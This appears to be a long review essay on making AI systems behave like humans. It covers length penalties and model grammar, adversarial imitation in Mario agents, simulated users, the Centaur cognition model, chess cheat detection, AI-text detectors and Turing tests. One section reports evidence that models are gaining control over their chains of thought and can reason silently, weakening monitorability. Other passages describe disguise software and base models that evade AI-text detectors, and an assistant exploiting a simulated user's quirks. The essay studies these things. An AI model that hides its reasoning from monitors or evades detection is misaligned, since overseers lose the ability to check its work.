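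All nine large models used inanimate subjects with verbs of this kind more often than people did, and they also used more uncommon word combinations. In conversation, most of them also put grammatically linked words further apart, and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

The human baseline is incomplete. The researchers used film and television subtitles to represent casual conversation, posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to represent coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. They did not count inanimate subjects or nouns used as verbs in the subtitles or the posts. They also could not use those two collections as a baseline for rare word combinations, because they had used them to decide which combinations were rare. The two differences that hold for all nine models are therefore based only on comparisons with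 the essays. A skilled adult may also use more unusual word combinations than a 15-year-old without being harder to read.

Clark and colleagues had no matching human text, so they used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a feature becomes less common after the round trip, the same content could have been expressed without it. For nearly all the large models, the translated text had fewer rare word combinations, and mostly fewer nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

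Translation software favours common phrasing, so it would probably remove some of these features from human writing as well. But it doesn't simplify all text equally. Text from the smaller Llama models and from Olmo's base and instruct versions, which are also small, changed the least, while text from Olmo Think, the reasoning version, changed about as much as text from the large models.

Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, but this does not show that RLVR caused the increase. Because of a technical fault, Think received a different system prompt from the other models in this study. Think also went through SFT on other models' reasoning, and Karouzos and colleagues found that it lost most of its variety at that stage.

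Claude Opus 5.5 went against the trend, with lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the three kinds of task. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Anthropic's models became more capable over the same period, so models can improve without writing denser prose. Clark and colleagues did not test readers, so their results do not show whether people find the newer model's writing easier to read.

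### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues suspect that models write densely because training rewards correct answers while the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) is limited and expensive. They couldn't inspect how companies train models, so they tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Many of the sentences could take either of two forms, one of them a token shorter, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Both forms counted as correct. The reward was

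reward = 1 for a correct, well-formed sentence (otherwise 0) − λ · number of tokens

where λ is the price of a token. The researchers tried four values of λ, from 0 to 0.1, with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.04, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

The formula for the penalised optimum predicts the effect. If the short form saves Δ tokens, then

ln(odds of the short form) = ln(odds in the starting model) + λ · Δ/β

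Suppose the starting model uses each form half the time and the short one saves one token. With β = 0.04, the best policy uses the short form 56% of the time when λ is 0.01, 68% when λ is 0.03 and 92% when λ is 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always uses the short form.

The results broadly followed this pattern. With the KL penalty, the short forms became gradually more common as the length penalty per token rose. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary this choice with the context, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. Because the trained model almost always dropped it, it no longer made this choice as people do, although a person might still write any one of its sentences.

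In the runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, both forms earned exactly the same reward, and the share of short forms ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the seed. Chance is the most likely reason. If one form happens to appear in more of the above-average outputs, training makes it more common, and nothing in the reward reverses the change. This is an example, in the choice of a single word, of the freedom that Sullivan and Koller describe.

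It also shows a limit of RL's Razor. Under the ideal conditions of Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, RL would preserve the starting model's mix of two equally good forms. Real training uses a finite number of samples, and here it did not preserve the mix. Going from an even split to a single form moves the model only 0.69 nats from its starting point, but a long chain of thought contains many such choices. A hundred independent ones would add up to 69 nats without changing the reward.

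The tendency to shorten spread to some sentences the model hadn't trained on. The model also began to drop "that" from phrases like "sure that" and "so that". It was much less likely to shorten unrelated constructions. Of the four the researchers tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty.

The experiment shows that a small penalty on length can change a model's grammar, but it does not show that this happened to the large models. RLVR does not always favour brevity. R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training because longer reasoning led to more correct answers. If companies penalise length, they probably do so to stop that growth, and Clark and colleagues' result suggests that the penalty could make sentences terser as well as fewer.

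### Monitoring what models write

Even without drift, a chain of thought can become less useful to a monitor, because a model could write fluent English that leaves out what matters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning contained, which would make it hard for them to hide anything there.

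By the end of the year the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

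One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the models it had tested before, the figure was at most about six minutes.

RLVR may not be the main cause of this change. OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes had the same effect. A model that imitates human writing better may therefore also need less written reasoning.

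## Systems trained to pass for people: game characters and simulated users

Maia's developers wanted human-like chess for its own sake. Other developers similarly want game characters that move believably, or simulated users and volunteers so they can try out a chatbot or an experiment before recruiting real people. Most of these systems learn by imitation, but some learn by reinforcement, with a reward for seeming human.

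### Adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell a system's behaviour from people's. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program records each situation and the action the policy chose.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these records and human ones. For each record, it estimates D, the probability that the action came from a person.
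3. In a common version, each of the policy's actions then earns a reward of ln D − ln(1 − D). This is 1.39 if D is 0.8, zero if D is 0.5 and −1.39 if D is 0.2.
4. RL makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The policy now behaves differently, so the discriminator has to train again.

If the mixture is half human and half machine, a perfect discriminator gives an action y the value p(y) / [p(y) + π(y)]. The reward simplifies to ln[p(y)/π(y)], and

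expected reward = Σ π(y) · ln[p(y)/π(y)] = −KL(π‖p)

With a perfect discriminator, the highest possible score is zero, and a policy reaches it only by matching people exactly, so maximising this reward is a way of imitating them.

In the earlier example, people answer A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the policy gives each answer a third of the time, the reward is 0.59 for A, −0.11 for B and −1.20 for C, so the policy shifts towards A. If it overshoots and always answers A, it gives that answer more often than people do. Once the discriminator is retrained, the reward for A falls to −0.51, and any B or C that the policy tries gets a large bonus.

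Real discriminators learn from limited data and can memorise a small set of demonstrations. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study a version safeguarded by a penalty for extreme rewards and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many episodes and demonstrations, whereas most earlier guarantees for general problems required four times as many. But their error includes both penalties, so it isn't quite the same as distance from people.

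The policy can also exploit anything the discriminator fails to detect, much as the models in Gao and colleagues' experiments exploited their reward models. Retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest behaviour helps, but it cannot correct for something the discriminator's inputs don't show. Suppose half of all players walk through an entire level and the other half run. A policy that chose between walking and running at random at every step, with equal probability, would have the right proportions at every moment. A discriminator that received only one moment at a time could not tell the policy from people, though anyone watching would see the difference at once.

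### Three characters for Super Mario

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) used adversarial imitation to make skilled characters in Super Mario Bros. play more like people. They first trained three characters by ordinary RL. All three earned 1 point for each new 16-tile stretch of a level and 5 for finishing. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "killer" also earned 2.5 for each enemy killed, up to a limit per stretch, and the "collector" also earned 2.5 for each coin or power-up.

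Skill depended heavily on how many levels the characters practised on. The runner could finish 9% of new levels within ten attempts after training on 100 levels, and 65% after training on 50,000. The collector improved from 20% to 86%. The killer peaked at 82% with 10,000 levels and then fell to 68%, perhaps because it had less practice on each one.

The researchers then continued training with a combined reward:

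total reward = game reward + λ · [ln D − ln(1 − D)]

With a perfect discriminator, this is the KL-penalised reward from earlier with λ in place of β, except that the KL divergence now covers both the situations a character gets into and what it does in them. An automated search found that weights of 1.2 for the runner, 2.9 for the killer and 2.5 for the collector gave the best agreement with human actions. The human examples came from 220 recorded games. Each character learned from 50 of these in its own style (short games for the runner, for instance). The sets overlapped somewhat, which left 95 games for testing.

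The test was the same as move-matching in chess. The table shows how often each character's first choice was the action the human player took.

| Training | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Imitation reward only | 35.5% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| Game reward, then both | 38.7% | 19.2% | 39.3% |

In Mario, the characters trained only to score almost never did what a person did. AlphaGo Zero's network, which also trained without human games, chose the same move as professionals about half the time. One likely reason is that in Mario many different sequences of button presses lead to the same place, so the reward does little to favour one over another.

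Imitation alone gave the highest average agreement, 39.7%, compared with 32.4% for the combined method, but the characters trained this way were less competent and hard to tell apart in style. Characters trained with both rewards kept more of their styles. The collector picked up 92% of the coins, and the killer's kills equalled 111% of the number of enemies present at the start, which is possible because enemies can reappear.

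The killer had the largest imitation weight but the lowest agreement. Imitation alone reached 41.6%, so its human examples were not unusually hard to copy. The low agreement more likely came from its game reward or the habits it had learned from that reward. A given λ can therefore have very different effects, depending on how much the game rewards departures from human play.

Arimura and colleagues claim human-likeness only in the sense of matching individual actions, and they did not ask anyone to watch the characters play.

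### Building from pieces of human movement

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs no discriminator. They trained a simulated robot hand to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. For each task they had 25 human demonstrations, most of which they used for training. They cut these into short overlapping sequences and trained a network to compress the sequences into a limited "codebook" of typical movements. They then used RL to train a policy that only chose which codebook entry to use next. The network turned that entry into a movement of up to nine steps, adapted to the current situation.

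The policy still maximises the task reward, but it can only choose among movements similar to ones people made. This limit acts like a prior of zero in the KL-penalised formula, where no reward can make the policy do something people never do. But the limit applies only to each short movement, so the policy can still combine them in an order no person would use.

The method made all three RL algorithms tested more human-like, but its effect on skill varied. Average success rose from 14% to 39% with one algorithm and from 19% to 28% with another. With RLPD, the strongest of the three, it fell from 68% to 52%, mostly because success at hammering dropped from 100% to 56%. RLPD opened the door 96% of the time without the restriction and 93% with it. Without the restriction, it pressed the handle with the back of the hand and pulled without gripping, which one viewer described as "glitching its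 hand through the door handle".

Nineteen people judged the results in two tests. In the first, they saw a video of a human demonstration beside a video of a program and picked the one they thought was human. They picked restricted RLPD 39% of the time, and ordinary RLPD and a behavioural clone 24% of the time each. Guessing at random would give 50%. Each figure rests on 76 judgements, so the 15-point improvement is about two standard errors. In the second test, most comparisons were between two programs. Restricted RLPD won 71% of its comparisons and the human demonstrations won 74%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the program can convincingly fool people, but the first test is more direct, and in it the judges usually identified the program.

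### Models trained to act as users

Companies train and test chat models in simulated conversations, usually by telling another chat model to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, suspected that a model trained to be a good assistant would be bad at this, because real users are terse, vague and changeable. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and trained base models to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The resulting models, called UserLMs, receive the conversation so far and a one-line summary of what the user wants. They also learn to end the conversation by producing a special token where the real user left.

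They measured fit by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On conversations from a separate dataset, UserLM with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of the same Llama model. Starting the training from an assistant instead of a base model gave worse results, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one. Six further tests compared the simulators' behaviour:

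| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending when the real user did (score out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Rating as human-written by an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 71% | 95% | – |

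In the role test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually dropped the role and tried to answer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model and a weaker assistant, stayed in role 80% of the time. The detector result needs careful interpretation, because such detectors mainly learn to recognise assistants' prose, and text can avoid being labelled as an assistant's without being especially human.

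Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help each simulator with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with UserLM. They consider the lower score more realistic. It may be, but no real users attempted the tasks. UserLM also conveyed less of the necessary information (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o) and often added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred because UserLM is harder to help than real people are.

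In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by RL, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. Other models scored the conversations. One simulated user was a chat model playing a role, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages. Then 283 real people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

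The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, so the training made no difference that people noticed. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the other trained assistant. On a separate benchmark of real requests, giving the role-player a persona and a real opening message improved the resulting assistant, but it still did worse than the one trained with the human-trained simulator. A larger role-player made no clear difference, whereas a larger human-trained simulator produced a better assistant.

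The failed training had appeared to succeed when the assistant was tested with the role-player it had trained with, where its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the human-trained simulator, it scored only 72.9. The assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5 with it and 88.7 with the role-player. Suh and colleagues suggest that the first assistant had optimised for the quirks of one artificial user. An imitation of people can thus become a source of reward that misses some faults, even when nobody intended it as a discriminator. The study covered only small assistants, and its human participants did only writing tasks.

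*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several other studies with similar results, in which simulated users wrote long, polite, cooperative messages and made assistants look better than they were.

### Centaur and artificial volunteers

Psychologists use imitation in a similar way. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them to produce Centaur. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss, so Centaur learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters write instructions.

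For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur also predicted better than Llama in experiments missing from its training data, including a three-option gambling game and a set of logic problems.

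Predicting the next choice in a real person's record is easier than producing a whole record. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swap. People stay with the good machine, then switch a few turns after the swap. A rule that says "repeat the last choice" predicts nearly all of their choices correctly, because it takes each last choice from the person's record, which shows when they switched. When the same rule has to produce a whole record by itself, it repeats its own choices and never switches.

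When Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the wrong machine to the end. The plain assistant version of Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more like a person, so an assistant is not always the worse stand-in for a person. However, the "participant" used for comparison in this task was a simple learning model, not a real person.

They also compared Centaur with human data on a task where people explore more when they have more turns left, and Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task because Centaur's average reward was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8) and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. The two results are compatible, since a simulator can match people on one measure of a task and fail to match them on another.

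Other critics doubt that Centaur uses the descriptions of the experiments at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur did not follow it and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them in two of the four tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same concern.

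The order to answer J is an odd test for a model meant to predict people's choices. The participants never received that order, and their recorded choices show they did not follow it, so a good predictor should disregard it. The results without any instructions are harder to dismiss, although Centaur did predict better with the full text.

Oh and Gobet (2026) partly answer this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then hid what participants saw and the feedback they got, but left their choices and the layout of the text. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance, so past choices alone cannot explain the models' accuracy. They also found that models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants, though the larger models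 were clearly better in new experiments. They started from base models, citing newer work by Binz and colleagues in which post-training made models of many kinds and sizes less like people.

Another objection would apply even if Centaur matched people's behaviour perfectly. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system reaches them in the same way, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters more to someone who wants to explain the mind than to someone who only needs a stand-in for volunteers.

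In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether an imperfect stand-in for people can still help find explanations of their behaviour. The team includes several of Centaur's developers and Strittmatter, who had worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Language-model agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products, designed experiments to tell the theories apart, ran the experiments on Centaur and revised whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers checked the two surviving theories against ten experiments with real people. The better one was typically off by about 14 percentage points in the share of people choosing a product. Two classic theories were off by 33 and 40 points, and the best theories produced by running the same procedure on people were off by 13.

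Jagadish and colleagues argue that, for the procedure to work, Centaur only has to be right about the differences between rival theories. The result is a good sign for Centaur, but it comes from one run on one task, which is similar to the tasks in Centaur's training data. The agents that wrote the theories can also draw on the psychology literature, so it would help to see how well they do with plain Llama instead of Centaur.

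### Predicting everyone and behaving like someone

In principle, a perfect predictor of human records would also be a perfect simulator. Suppose 60% of people always answer A, 30% always answer B and 10% always answer C. A perfect predictor assigns those probabilities to a person's first answer, then predicts with certainty that every later answer will be the same. If it generates answers and bases each prediction on the ones it has already generated, it starts with A, B or C in the human proportions and then repeats that answer, as one person would.

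A predictor that ignored its earlier answers would still get the proportions right on each question, but it would answer each one like a different person. It would give the same answer to five questions in a row only 8% of the time, whereas everyone in this population does so. Real models fall between these two extremes, and when they run alone their errors can build up, as a behavioural clone's do on long tasks.

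Predicting everyone's text also takes more knowledge than any one person has. This creates a problem for researchers who use language models to study reading. People slow down at words they did not expect, so researchers can estimate a word's difficulty from the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it. If a sentence names the capital of Burkina Faso, a reader who doesn't know it might give "Ouagadougou" a probability of 1%, or 4.6 nats of surprise. A large model might give it 95%, or 0.05 nats, and would wrongly predict that the reader will have no trouble.

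Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what writers wrote, which is not always what a reader would expect. Up to a point, a model that predicts text better also matches readers' expectations better, but once it knows more than the reader, further improvement in predicting text can make the match worse. The linguists Oh and Linzen (2026) therefore argue that a model of how people predict language has to be made less superhuman.

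Fine-tuning a model on human choices doesn't necessarily give it human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory very different from a person's. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a reposted news story, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Centaur's training included predicting people's answers in memory experiments, but it still remembered far more than they could.

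## Telling the two apart from their outputs

An outsider often has a system's outputs but no record of how its developers trained it. There are four main ways to compare these outputs with what people produce.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a model of human behaviour | The system's outputs, and a model trained on human records of the same task | Anything the human model itself gets wrong |
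| Trained discriminator | Large samples from both people and the system | Differences its inputs don't show, and systems unlike those it trained on |
| Comparison of spread | Many answers to the same prompts, from people and from the system | Answers as varied as people's but different in content |
| Human judges | People to judge, and ideally a real person to compare with | Differences that judges don't notice |

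In the 60/30/10 example with answers A, B and C, human answers average 0.90 nats of surprise. A system that always answers C averages 2.30, so its answers look improbable. A system that always answers A averages 0.51, which is also suspicious because people aren't that predictable. The simplest detector of AI text looks for this second sign. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as computing a text's average log-likelihood under a language model and treating a high value as a sign of AI. An average can also hide differences. A system that answered A 78% of the time, C 22% of the time and never B would also average about 0.90 nats.

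The human model can misjudge the strongest players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied at least 76% of the raw Lichess data for players rated above 3000. A model trained on that data would learn to treat engine play as human. Even with those accounts removed, Maia-3 underestimates how well the best players calculate. Carlson's model adds Stockfish's evaluations to Maia-3's predictions. Its loss was less than 1% below Maia-3's for players rated 2500 to 2800, but 22% below for players rated above 3000. Judged by Maia-3 alone, an elite player's best moves would look less human than they are.

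A discriminator learns directly from the two samples, so it needs no separate human model. Given one answer, either from a person or from the system that always answers C, the best discriminator is right 95% of the time. It attributes every C to the system, so it is wrong only about the one person in ten who also answers C. Success on fresh examples shows that the two sources differ, but failure could mean either that they are alike or that the discriminator is too weak.

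A model's answers must be sampled repeatedly to show how much they vary. If 60% of people answer A to a question, a single A matches the most common human answer, but twenty people chosen at random would all answer A only about once in 27,000 tries.

### A worked example from chess

Suppose, purely for illustration, that honest players pick the engine's first choice in 45% of positions and players using an engine pick it in 90%. Someone matches the engine in 26 positions out of 30. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this record is under each explanation:

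likelihood ratio = (0.90/0.45)²⁶ · (0.10/0.55)⁴ ≈ 73,000

Each match doubles the odds of engine use, and each mismatch divides them by 5.5. Together, the matches and mismatches in the record multiply the odds by about 73,000. If one player in 10,000 cheats, the odds start at 9,999 to 1 against engine use and end at about 7.3 to 1 in favour, a probability of 88%. If one player in 50 cheats, the same record gives a probability above 99.9%.

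The result also depends heavily on the 45%. If these positions were easier than usual and an honest player would have matched the engine in 60% of them, the ratio falls to about 148. With one cheat in 10,000, the probability of cheating is then only 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that positions are independent and that a cheat uses the engine in every position. A player who consulted the engine in one position out of ten would match its move 49.5% of the time. Over 30 positions, that is only half a standard deviation above an honest player's average.

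### Detecting engine use in practice

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) relies on the work of Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes two stages, a quick screening and a full test.

The screening program measures how often a player matched the engine and how much value the player's moves lost, then compares the results with averages for the player's rating. Players rated 1400 match Stockfish's first choice about 39% of the time, and players rated 2800 about 61%. The program reports the result on a scale with an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. It analyses every game the same way, by default from move 9 to move 60. People who check games by hand can go wrong by picking out a suspicious run of moves afterwards or by counting a match whenever the engine briefly preferred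 the player's move.

Regan does not treat a high screening score as proof of cheating. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so some honest players will get very high scores by chance. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75, five standard deviations above expectation, but won only four points out of nine.

The full test estimates how likely the player was to choose each legal move in each position. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, explains that the model combines an engine's valuation of every move with a few numbers describing a player's skill, which he fitted to in-person games from 2010 to 2019. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected number of matches and a standard deviation. The z-score is then

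z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

In the invented example, the expected number is 13.5 and the standard deviation 2.7, so 26 matches give a z-score of 4.6. Unlike the likelihood ratio, the z-score needs no assumption about how cheats play. A Czech edition of the rules, chess.cz's *FAIR PLAY PRAVIDLA* (2025), says Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved. It lists z-scores for three things: matching the engine's first choice, choosing moves of equal value, and the average value lost. According to Regan, the full test most often finds that the player simply faced easier positions than usual, which lowers the score.

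Regan treats z = 2.5 as the minimum for strong statistical support when there is other evidence, and z = 5 as the level at which statistics alone might suffice. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a player whose score passes the official threshold is presumed to have cheated and must prove otherwise.

An honest player reaches z = 5 by chance about once in 3.5 million records. At 100,000 records a year, that is one false alarm every 35 years, if the model is accurate that far from the average. Lower scores are much weaker evidence. An honest player reaches z = 3.54 about once in 5,000 records, and Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person. Among 10,000 players, about two honest ones would score that high, alongside one or two cheats. Online, where he estimates that between one in 200 and one in 50 players cheat, there would be 50 to 200 cheats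 and about two honest players with such a score.

Errors in the ratings also affect the z-score. During the pandemic, official ratings didn't change while many young players improved, and Regan has had to estimate their true strength. If a player's rating is 300 points too low, the expected match rate is too low by roughly five percentage points. Over 300 positions, that alone adds about 1.6 to the z-score. The model also doesn't account for thinking time, partly because many records don't include it.

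A player with a normal score may still have cheated, since occasional help barely changes the averages. Magnus Carlsen accused Hans Niemann of cheating. According to TIME, Regan found Niemann's recent play within the expected range for his rating but did not exonerate him. Brown (2026) reports in *Chess federation suspends former world champion* that FIDE suspended Vladimir Kramnik for at least a year for publicly alleging cheating without adequate evidence. Kramnik said he would appeal.

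### Detecting AI text

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are discriminators trained on large collections of human and AI text. Three groups have tested them independently. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026). Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite abstracts from four fields (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) includes a smaller check on more varied text.

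| Study | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 19.4% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 44.2% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | None |

Both detectors rarely flag text that people wrote without help, but the share of AI text they miss varies widely. This depends partly on how much the AI contributed. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed 2.6% and GPTZero 15.7%. When it only refined the existing abstract, they missed 35.6% and 62.4%. These may not all be errors, because the ideas and much of the content were still the author's. A detector strict enough to catch such edits will also flag people who used AI only to polish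 their own work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use also raises false positives for both detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI text through a commercial program designed to disguise it, both detectors missed at least 96%.

A flag from Pangram is much stronger evidence than a "human" verdict. Pangram flagged about 20% of the abstracts rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer and 0.02% of human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that Muse-Glimmer wrote the text by about 1,000. A "human" verdict lowers those odds by only a fifth. The factor of 1,000 is rough because the rate for human abstracts rests on a single false positive.

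Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Even if Pangram's false-positive rate were 0.11%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, it would wrongly flag only about one of the roughly 970 submissions. But that rate applies only to text written entirely by humans, not to papers whose authors used a model for editing.

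General-purpose models can now also tell AI-written text from human text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave ten models a simple prompt and more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram flagged none of them. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so this is not an independent test of its product.

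### What the detectors pick up

Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to test whether machine text has enough in common for a detector trained on one model to recognise another. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier versions caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's, which is below the 1% rate for human abstracts.

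Nakajima and Mizuno measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each pair of versions. The greater the divergence, the less well a detector trained on one version worked on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). The detectors had apparently learned the habits of particular model generations. Training on every version helped only partly. Running all 23 detectors together wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, while a single detector trained on a mixture of versions missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

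Individual companies' models also have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the developer of 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, no model they tested was right more than 35% of the time.

Base models are a more direct test of whether detectors recognise machine origin, because they are as artificial as the chat models built from them. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models continue the first sentence of each of 256 human passages, then scored only the continuations. For text from the base version of Llama 3 8B, the average probability of being human was 96.7% according to GPTZero and 98.8% according to Pangram. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The pattern was similar for a Qwen model and when the opening sentence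 came from an AI.

A further experiment points to later training as the likely cause. Xu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models again, this time only to predict web text. This restored much of their human score, even though the text was still entirely machine-made.

Other detectors also do worse on base models. Across three model families, the detector in *SPADE* (2026) had an average AUROC of 94.4% for instruction-tuned models and 77.6% for base models. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so guessing would give 50%. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that the newer Pangram 4 flags some text from small base models but less from larger ones. Base-model text is therefore harder to detect but not identical to human text, and detectors might improve if trained on more of it.

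Human readers also find a chat model's writing harder to identify as AI after the model has been trained to imitate people. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people's accuracy at telling AI tweets from human ones fell from 61% to 54% when the model had been fine-tuned on human posts.

This evidence suggests that current detectors mostly pick up the effects of later training. It does not show that they pick up reward training in particular, because instruction-tuned models have usually also had supervised fine-tuning.

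### Human judges and the Turing test

In the standard Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. Judges who can't tell the difference pick the machine half the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with students and online workers. Some of the models received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The other models' prompt contained only some background information, the fact that they were in a Turing test, and an instruction to convince the judge they were human. In a later experiment with online workers, the games lasted 15 minutes. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person.

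| System | Persona prompt, 5 minutes | No persona, 5 minutes | Persona prompt, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
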